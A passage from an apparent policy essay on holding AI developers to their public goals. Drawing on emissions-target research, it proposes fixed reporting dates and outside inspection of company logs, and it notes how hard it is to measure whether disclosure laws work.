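Emissions targets were measurable and had potentially powerful readers, but hardly anyone checked the results. Jiang and colleagues therefore want outside bodies to track targets, especially those that disappear, and companies to announce their results on fixed dates, as they do with profits. An AI developer could adopt fixed reporting dates immediately. For example, Anthropic could name a day in late January for reporting on all the goals due this winter, so that journalists would know when to ask.

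Checking a company's disclosures also requires someone with access to more than the company's own account. Mine inspectors go underground at least four times a year, whatever the owner has written. Nobody has an equivalent right to inspect Anthropic's logs and find out which critical systems are missing from them.

The effect of disclosure is easier to see when researchers can compare companies that must disclose with companies that don't have to. The new state laws might eventually allow this comparison, since they cover only developers above a certain size. But there are few large AI developers, they differ greatly from the small ones, and they copy each other's practices. If every developer published a roadmap in the same year and security improved everywhere, researchers would have trouble telling whether the roadmaps caused the improvement.
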